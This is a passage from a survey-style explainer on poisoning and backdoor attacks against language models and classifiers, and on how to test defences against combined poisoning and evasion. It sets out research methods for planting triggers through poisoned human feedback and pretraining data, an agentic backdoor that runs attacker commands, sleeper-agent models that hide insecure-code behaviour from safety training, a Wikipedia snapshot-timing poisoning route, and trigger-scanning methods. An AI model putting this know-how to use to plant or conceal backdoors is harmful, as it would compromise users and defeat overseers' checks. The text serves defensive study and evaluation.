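Shao and colleagues also tested BEAT, a detector that looks for inputs that sharply change a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught 98% of one type of injection on a model poisoned through preference training, 25% on a model poisoned through instruction tuning, and 81% on the original, unpoisoned model. It therefore seems to detect some injections rather than the poisoning, and it missed most of the simplest injections on all three models.

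### Poisoned human feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who wants a trigger that works as a jailbreak for any harmful request. The attacker is one of the people paid to provide feedback for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. RLHF has three steps:

1. Annotators write prompts and choose the better of two answers to each.
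2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The malicious annotator writes harmful requests that contain the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. With only 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 in all), a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher just 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. Its accuracy without the trigger was unaffected.

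The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. For models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. In the third step the model writes its own answers, and the attacker can't insert harmful ones or score them. The model has to produce some harmful answers by itself before the corrupted reward model can encourage them. The attacker needed to poison less, about 3%, when targeting only one harmful topic or when the victim ran the third step twice.

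Rando and Tramèr compare their attack on human feedback with an earlier attack on instruction tuning, which took about 100 poisoned examples, a twentieth as many. The earlier attack had narrower goals, such as making the model negative about a chosen name. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on their own data with supervised learning alone, poisoning even 10% of the data didn't create a jailbreak that worked on new requests. On their evidence, poisoning human feedback takes more examples than poisoning instruction tuning but produces a more general backdoor.

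Later work weakens the second half of that comparison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a trigger that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests from a separate test set. Their poisoned examples contained full harmful answers from jailbroken models, which may be why the backdoor generalised.

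The 5% figure also depends on conditions that a developer can change. The attacker both wrote the prompts and judged the answers, the developer reused the same prompts in the third step, and nobody checked the labels. The attack would be harder if one person wrote each prompt and another judged the answers. Searching the data for harmful requests wouldn't help, because feedback data is supposed to contain them so that the model can learn to refuse.

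### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe pretraining poison as a percentage of the data, which suggests that larger models are safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

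The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result for the more worrying backdoor that defeats refusals. When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the success rate. A data filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents therefore only forces the attacker to plant 2,500 instead of 250, which may not be much harder. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.

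Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish because they could measure this during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and of little use to most attackers. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

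Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole process for a more harmful behaviour, using a backdoor that makes an agent run a command the attacker chose. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained each on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The attacker contributes at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and knows nothing about the rest of the training.

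The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned. In the middle column, the attacker has to place a rare trigger in material the agent reads, as in prompt injection. In the last column, the trigger is ordinary text that appears in some users' own requests.

| Parameters | Trigger placed by the attacker | Trigger in the user's request |
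|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 10.5 | 92.7 |

In the most successful version of the attack, the victim supplies the trigger, so no attacker is needed at inference. A threat model that assumes someone must tamper with the input would not cover this attack. On prompts without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on capability tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

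The rates look high partly because they count any success in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one success across many users and sessions. That argument is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer.

The agent experiment also suggests that 250 documents wouldn't be enough for every purpose. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, reliably made pretrained models of similar size to the agent produce gibberish. At their lowest poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used slightly more poison, about 500,000 tokens, but the finished agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, and nobody has measured how many documents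 a larger agent would need.

### Sleeper agents and adversarial training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the *Sleeper Agents* models normally wrote secure code, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when a trigger was present. Neither instruction tuning, reinforcement learning nor adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour.

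Adversarial training, which here means searching for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalising the misbehaviour, sometimes made the backdoor problem worse. The search tends to find prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, so the model learns to behave well on those prompts without being penalised for misbehaving on the exact trigger. In image classifiers, adversarial training strengthened some backdoors by making the model rely more on the trigger, whereas here it seems to have made the model recognise the trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the outcome as a false impression of safety, since the model passes more tests but still has its backdoor.

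The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves. Later work has found that the backdoors are less durable than the 2024 results suggested. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters repeated a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates stopped the hostile phrase in all three but reduced their capabilities somewhat.

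Training the models to talk like pirates seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when they were retrained to talk normally. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the training continued. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor whatever the researchers tried. The outcome depended on details a defender wouldn't know, such as the optimiser used to plant the backdoor.

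The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 finding that such training can hide a backdoor. Its results do suggest testing a repaired model again after any later fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues provide further evidence that backdoors can persist through later training. In their largest model, the attack's success rate with the naturally occurring trigger was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

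### Why ordinary hostile prompts miss a trigger

Safety testers usually try known jailbreaks and injections, or search for new ones. They are looking for wording that the model handles badly, but a planted trigger can be any text the attacker chooses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers. If a tester tries 10,000 hostile prompts and none succeeds, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.03%, but the test gives almost no information about prompts that contain the trigger.

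A search for a backdoor's trigger could succeed if part of the trigger had a visible effect. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) planted a three-word trigger that made a small model label negative film reviews as positive. The full trigger worked 99% of the time. One of its words alone worked 21% of the time, not far above the 10% error rate of a model without the backdoor. A tester who tried that word alone would probably not have noticed anything unusual.

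Other backdoored models respond to only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model (270 million parameters). Larger Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, as adversarial training did by accident in some of the 2024 experiments.

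### Searching a model for its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that avoids guessing triggers. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the output reproduces training data, including poisoned examples.
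2. Collect strings that recur in this output.
3. Score each string by how much it affects the model like a trigger.
4. Add the best ten candidates to ordinary questions and check whether any of them changes the answers drastically.

The score for a candidate string $x$ combines three measurements, each averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 A(x) + w_2 H(x) + w_3 D(x)$$

A low score is suspicious. $A$ is low when the model attends little to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. $H$ is low when the candidate makes the output very predictable, which is also the sign used by STRIP for images. $D$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the three measurements.

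The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It detected 83% of backdoored Llama 3.1 8B models, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT. It needs the model's weights but no training and no knowledge of the trigger. Its last step needs a measure of bad behaviour, though, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used one for fixed phrases and another for insecure code.

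These backdoors were planted through fine-tuning and used fixed triggers. Poison from pretraining might be harder to extract, because it makes up a tiny part of the model's training data. Extraction might also miss a trigger that can take many forms, such as the naturally occurring one in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

A detector can be useful even if it never sets off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranks suspicious prompts. For one sleeper agent built on Llama 2, the top group were phrases close in meaning to the trigger, none of which made the model misbehave. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would have dismissed these phrases, but an investigator could start a narrower search from them.

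### Limiting what a triggered model can do

Developers can also limit the harm from a backdoor they haven't found. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than cleaning the data, because filters would have to catch nearly all the poison, and developers can't remove a trigger from users' requests if it is ordinary text the users need. They recommend running agents in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible, screening commands before they run, and asking a person to approve risky ones. These measures apply whether a command came from a backdoor, a prompt injection or both.

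They work best when the harmful action is easy to recognise, as a command that downloads and runs an unknown program should be. A coding agent that adds a subtle vulnerability to otherwise normal work would be much harder to catch. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether poisoned pretraining data can cause that behaviour, but the 2024 sleeper agents wrote vulnerable code after researchers fine-tuned them to do so. A permission check wouldn't catch such an agent, so somebody would have to review its code.

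## Evaluating a deployed model against both attacks

Limiting what a model can do reduces the harm from an attack, but the developer still needs to know how often attacks succeed. A developer who controls training can measure this directly by training several copies of the model, some on clean data and some on data they have poisoned themselves, and then running evasion attacks on all of them.

### Four conditions

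The tester measures accuracy under every combination of the two attacks:

| Condition | Training data | Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | Clean | Unaltered | $A_0$ |
| Training attack only | Poisoned | Unaltered, or with the trigger exactly as planted | $A_P$ |
| Inference attack only | Clean | Altered by an evasion search | $A_E$ |
| Both attacks | Poisoned | Altered by an evasion search, plus the trigger if there is one | $A_{PE}$ |

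Everything else stays the same, including the architecture, training settings, defences, test inputs and the effort put into each search. The joint attacker gets the same budget at each stage as the single-stage attackers, unless the threat model has one shared budget.

Backdoor tests need an extra control. A trigger such as a sticker that hides part of a road sign can cause errors even in a clean model, so the tester should also put the trigger on inputs to the clean models, with and without an evasion search. Otherwise the tester will blame the poisoning for errors that the trigger would have caused anyway.

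Two quantities summarise the results:

$$G = \min(A_P, A_E) - A_{PE} \qquad\qquad I = A_P + A_E - A_0 - A_{PE}$$

$G$ is the accuracy lost under both attacks beyond the loss from the worse single attack. An operator who tested each attack separately would have missed this loss. $I$ is the amount by which the loss under both attacks exceeds the sum of the two separate losses. In the earlier threshold classifier, accuracy was 100% with no attack, 80% under either attack alone and 40% under both, so $G$ is 40 percentage points and $I$ is 20.

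$I$ can be misleading when one attack alone removes most of the model's accuracy, because accuracy can't fall below zero. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment with a GCN on PubMed, accuracy was 78% with no attack, 12% after poisoning, 41% after evasion and 3% after both. The separate losses add up to 103 points, but the model could lose at most 78. $I$ is therefore −28, even though the combined attack was the most damaging of the three and $G$ is 9.

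Recording the result for each test input also helps identify inputs that pass both single-stage tests but fail under the joint attack.

### Repeated runs and several budgets

Training involves random choices, so comparing one clean model with one poisoned model isn't enough. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor, triggered by the meaningless word "cf", in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that judges whether film reviews are positive. With six poisoned reviews among 67,349, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% over five training runs, and the standard error of the average was 5.7 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 40 runs. With 67 poisoned reviews, the attack worked about 98% of the time with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a few runs are enough once an attack is reliable.

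Testing with a single poisoning budget isn't enough either. Waheed and colleagues also trained the model with differential privacy, which protects the people whose data the model learns from by capping the influence of each training record and adding noise. Smaller values of the parameter $\epsilon$ mean stricter protection. The table shows the backdoor's success rate in per cent.

| Poisoned reviews | Ordinary training | Private, $\epsilon = 8$ | Private, $\epsilon = 1$ |
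|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Differential privacy would look like an excellent defence against backdoors to a tester who tried only 67 poisoned reviews, and useless to one who tried only 3,367. It caps each record's influence separately, so it does little against thousands of records that all push the model the same way.

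There is also a theoretical guarantee, but it is much weaker than the measured protection. To reduce the quantity that a poisoning attack tries to minimise by a factor of $\tau$, an attacker has to alter at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\tau$ records. At $\epsilon = 1$, a tenfold reduction requires at least three records, so the guarantee only rules out achieving it with one or two.

If the two stages share a budget, the tester has to try several ways of dividing it, such as giving 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% to training and the rest to inference. The 0% and 100% splits are the single-stage attacks, so the worst result can't be milder than either of them. Erdogan and colleagues split the budget equally, and evasion alone sometimes did more damage than their joint attack. Picking the worst of five noisy results exaggerates the damage a little, so the tester should measure the chosen split again on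 newly trained models.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In every condition, the attacker should know about the defence and plan around it. For example, poison that alters only non-robust features tends to fail against adversarial training. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu et al., 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, describes poison that alters stable features instead and lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models. A tester who reused poison designed for ordinary models would miss this vulnerability.

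The evasion search also has to adapt. According to the same survey, differentially private training can make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. PGD then fails, but an attack that doesn't use gradients may still work. The tester should therefore include at least one gradient-free attack, particularly if PGD does surprisingly badly.

The joint condition is worth running twice, once with the poison planned around the later evasion and once without, as Erdogan and colleagues did. The difference between the results shows how much planning adds for this model.

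### Cost, and models of unknown origin

Training takes most of the computation. Suppose a developer adversarially trains a CIFAR-10 model for 100 passes through 50,000 images, with about eight gradient calculations per image in each pass. One model takes 40 million calculations, so five clean and five poisoned copies take 400 million. A thorough PGD test, with 20 steps and ten restarts on 10,000 images, adds only 2 million per model. Testing three poisoning budgets would require 20 models, and the five-way grid for a shared budget would require 25. Optimising the poison takes further computation, and for some attacks on large image collections it already takes too much to be practical.

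Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model twice. They could instead run the test on smaller models, or poison only the fine-tuning data. Both give less direct evidence about the deployed model, and the second does not measure the effect of poison in the pretraining data.

Nobody can run this test on a finished model of unknown origin. The tester has one set of weights and doesn't know whether the training data was clean or poisoned, so they can't tell which row of the table a measurement belongs to. If there is a trigger, the tester doesn't know it and can't add it to the inputs. Running PGD on the model measures its resistance to evasion without the trigger, and an AdvTrojan model passes that test. Backdoor detectors may help, but some backdoors are provably undetectable.

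The protocol therefore evaluates a training process, including its data sources and defences. Someone who downloads a model can still apply the protocol to their own part of the process by poisoning copies of their fine-tuning data. They should attack the version they will deploy, since compression and retraining can change the result.

### What existing benchmarks and libraries measure

The best-known public benchmarks each cover one row of the table besides clean accuracy. RobustBench, released in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of evasion attacks. Researchers submit finished models, and the benchmark has no poisoned versions to compare them with. BackdoorBench, released in 2022, trains models on poisoned data, applies defences and measures how often the trigger still works. It doesn't search for a perturbation on top of the trigger.

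Both benchmarks report "robust accuracy", but BackdoorBench uses the term for the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, so the two numbers measure accuracy under different attacks. To get a first estimate for the missing row, a tester could take BackdoorBench's defended models and run RobustBench's attacks on triggered images.

A software library could make this easier. Waheed and colleagues found that none of 11 earlier libraries could test how a defence affects risks other than those it is designed to reduce. Their own library, Amulet, covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. It includes PGD, BadNets, adversarial training and a filter for outliers in training data. The modules share one interface, so a tester should be able to train a model on BadNets data and run PGD on it directly. However, Waheed and colleagues tested each defence against one attack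 at a time, so the tester would have to set up the joint condition and add adaptive attacks.

### Predicting whether defences interfere

Duddu and colleagues' 2023 survey describes how to predict a defence's side effects without training a model. It lists factors such as the size of the model and the distance between training examples and the decision boundary, and records whether each one helps or hinders a given defence and a given attack. If a factor affects the defence and the attack in the same direction, the defence probably makes the attack easier.

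The survey's table lists two factors that affect both adversarial training and poisoning, and they lead to opposite predictions. Adversarial training and poisoning both work better in larger models, which suggests that adversarial training increases the risk of poisoning. But a long tail of rare cases in the data makes adversarial training less effective and poisoning more effective, which suggests that adversarial training reduces that risk. The survey leaves such conflicts to expert judgement, so its method gives no clear prediction for this pair. The experiments described earlier found effects in both directions.

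Differential privacy suppressed small backdoors in the film-review model, but according to the survey it can also make evasion easier, because it leaves training examples closer to the decision boundary. One study cited in the survey found the opposite with other training settings. A developer who wanted to use differential privacy against poisoning would therefore need to test the model under all four conditions to find out whether it had become safer overall.

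*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) addresses the related problem of whether two defences still work when a developer uses both. Its method, Def\Con, predicts a conflict if the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one depends on, or undoes the earlier one's changes. For example, adversarial training can erase a backdoor that an owner has planted in their own model as a watermark. On 30 previously untested combinations, Def\Con's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on working combinations and its accuracy on failing ones) was 86%. The simpler rule that defences conflict if they act at the same stage scored 36%.

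The 2024 paper classes defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible, on the grounds that both suppress outliers. Its evidence is two earlier papers that each modified the training objective to handle both problems. These show that someone can design a compatible pair, but not that two existing defences will work together, and Weng and colleagues' results with adversarial training were mixed. Even two defences that work well side by side may fail against a joint attack, because each might stop only the part of the attack it was designed for.

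### Scoring risks with FRAME

Running every possible attack is too expensive, so a developer needs some way to decide which ones to test. *FRAME* ranks attacks by estimated risk:

1. The system's owner picks one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire. It asks, for example, how easily this attacker could alter the training data or submit inputs, and how bad various failures would be. The answers become scores between 0 and 1.
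2. A table lists the access and knowledge that each attack requires. FRAME multiplies the corresponding scores to get the attack's feasibility, then rescales the result.
3. It multiplies feasibility by the success rate that published papers report for similar attacks on similar systems.
4. It multiplies this likelihood by a score for the harm, and expresses the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

(The printed formula for harm gets smaller as the damage gets worse. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

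FRAME scores attacks one at a time. Backdoors are a partial exception, because its table lists them as requiring both access to the training data and a way to submit the trigger. But the method has no step for combining a poisoning attack with a separate evasion attack, and its published success rates come mostly from single-stage tests.

The same arithmetic could handle a joint attack if somebody measured its success rate. Suppose an attacker's feasibility score is 0.9 for submitting inputs and 0.4 for altering training data. Without the rescaling, evasion has a feasibility of 0.9 and the joint attack, which requires both, has 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the model is adversarially trained, evasion might succeed 20% of the time and the joint attack 95%. The likelihoods are then 0.18 for evasion and 0.34 for the joint attack, so the joint attack is the bigger risk even though it is harder to carry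 out.

One of FRAME's test cases, an online shop that uses a model to rank product reviews, would suit a joint test well. The attacker poses as a buyer. Each review is an input to the model, and the questionnaire also includes a question about how easily such reviews could end up in the training data. FRAME's five highest-ranked attacks on this system all take place at inference, and evasion ranks first with a score of 5.98.

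After a simulated round of adversarial retraining, the evasion score fell to 1.80, while the scores for attacks that retraining isn't known to stop didn't change. A defence can never raise a score in this scheme, so a developer relying on it would have no warning that adversarial training might strengthen a backdoor. The update also multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining, although the old score already included a success rate, and this double counting understates the remaining risk.

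System owners and outside experts reviewed FRAME's rankings for six real systems and mostly agreed with them, and the experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. They saw the rankings before judging them, which may have influenced their answers. The success rates also deserve some caution, because a language model extracted them from papers and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

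### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance and doesn't require any particular test, whether for one attack or both together. It gives developers common terms for attacks, organises them by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and discusses defences against evasion and poisoning separately. *FRAME* similarly observes that the previous edition left system owners to decide which risks matter most.

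Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

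The Act lists both attacks but doesn't require providers to test for them together. A provider could reasonably read the list as a set of separate items. But the general duty of resilience is broader than the list, and a provider who knows that outsiders can reach both the training data and the inputs would have trouble arguing that separate tests are enough.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should check the dates in the version now in force.

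### Whether one attacker controls both stages

Some researchers doubt that joint attacks are worth testing, because few people can reach both the training data and the live inputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which provides the most direct evidence, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry in 2023. Only 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% said that third parties could access the test inputs as well.

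Real attackers also seem to prefer simple methods against systems that rely on machine learning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and argue that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions, where an outsider can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query it. It cites the 2022 paper's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but adds no new evidence.

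*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics attacked a real product to show that it was possible, and it is unclear who would have a reason to do so outside research.

A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that joint attacks are rare if companies aren't looking for them. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Such organisations might not notice a joint attack or might mistake it for ordinary errors.

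The 4.7% is about 13 people, out of roughly 18 whose training data was accessible to outsiders, so in most of those cases outsiders could also query the model. Across all respondents, 39.5% let outsiders query the model, so if the two kinds of access were unrelated, only about 2.6% would have reported both. With so few people the difference may be chance, but it would make sense for open projects to allow both kinds of access.

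More importantly, the question covered only direct access to the final training set, but an attacker can also tamper with data before the company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half. Carlini and colleagues showed that buying expired domains is a cheap way to poison such sources.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that doesn't require owning a website. Many training sets include Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots capture articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when a given page will be captured. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live article. Random timing, or a delay that gives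 editors time to remove bad edits, would make this attack much harder.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but cruder poisoning has happened. Cinà and colleagues describe extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. They also mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users. In both cases the attackers used ordinary public access and no optimisation.

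Attackers can also target systems through reused models. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need access to anyone's training data. To exploit the model later, they only need to submit inputs, as any customer can.

The attackers at the two stages can be different people. Poison like that of Mehra and colleagues or Shao and colleagues makes a model easier for anyone to attack, even someone who doesn't know about the poison.

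The survey and the work on real attackers are still useful for choosing realistic attack budgets. Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs, while 34.6% allowed inputs but kept the model private. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. For most companies, then, a joint test should give the inference attacker no access to the weights and try both a small query limit and no limit. It should also include simple changes such as cropping and blurring, which real attackers already use. A company that trains only on its own records and accepts inputs only from its own staff can reasonably give the joint test low priority. One that fine-tunes a downloaded model and opens it to the public is exposed to attack both in training and in use.
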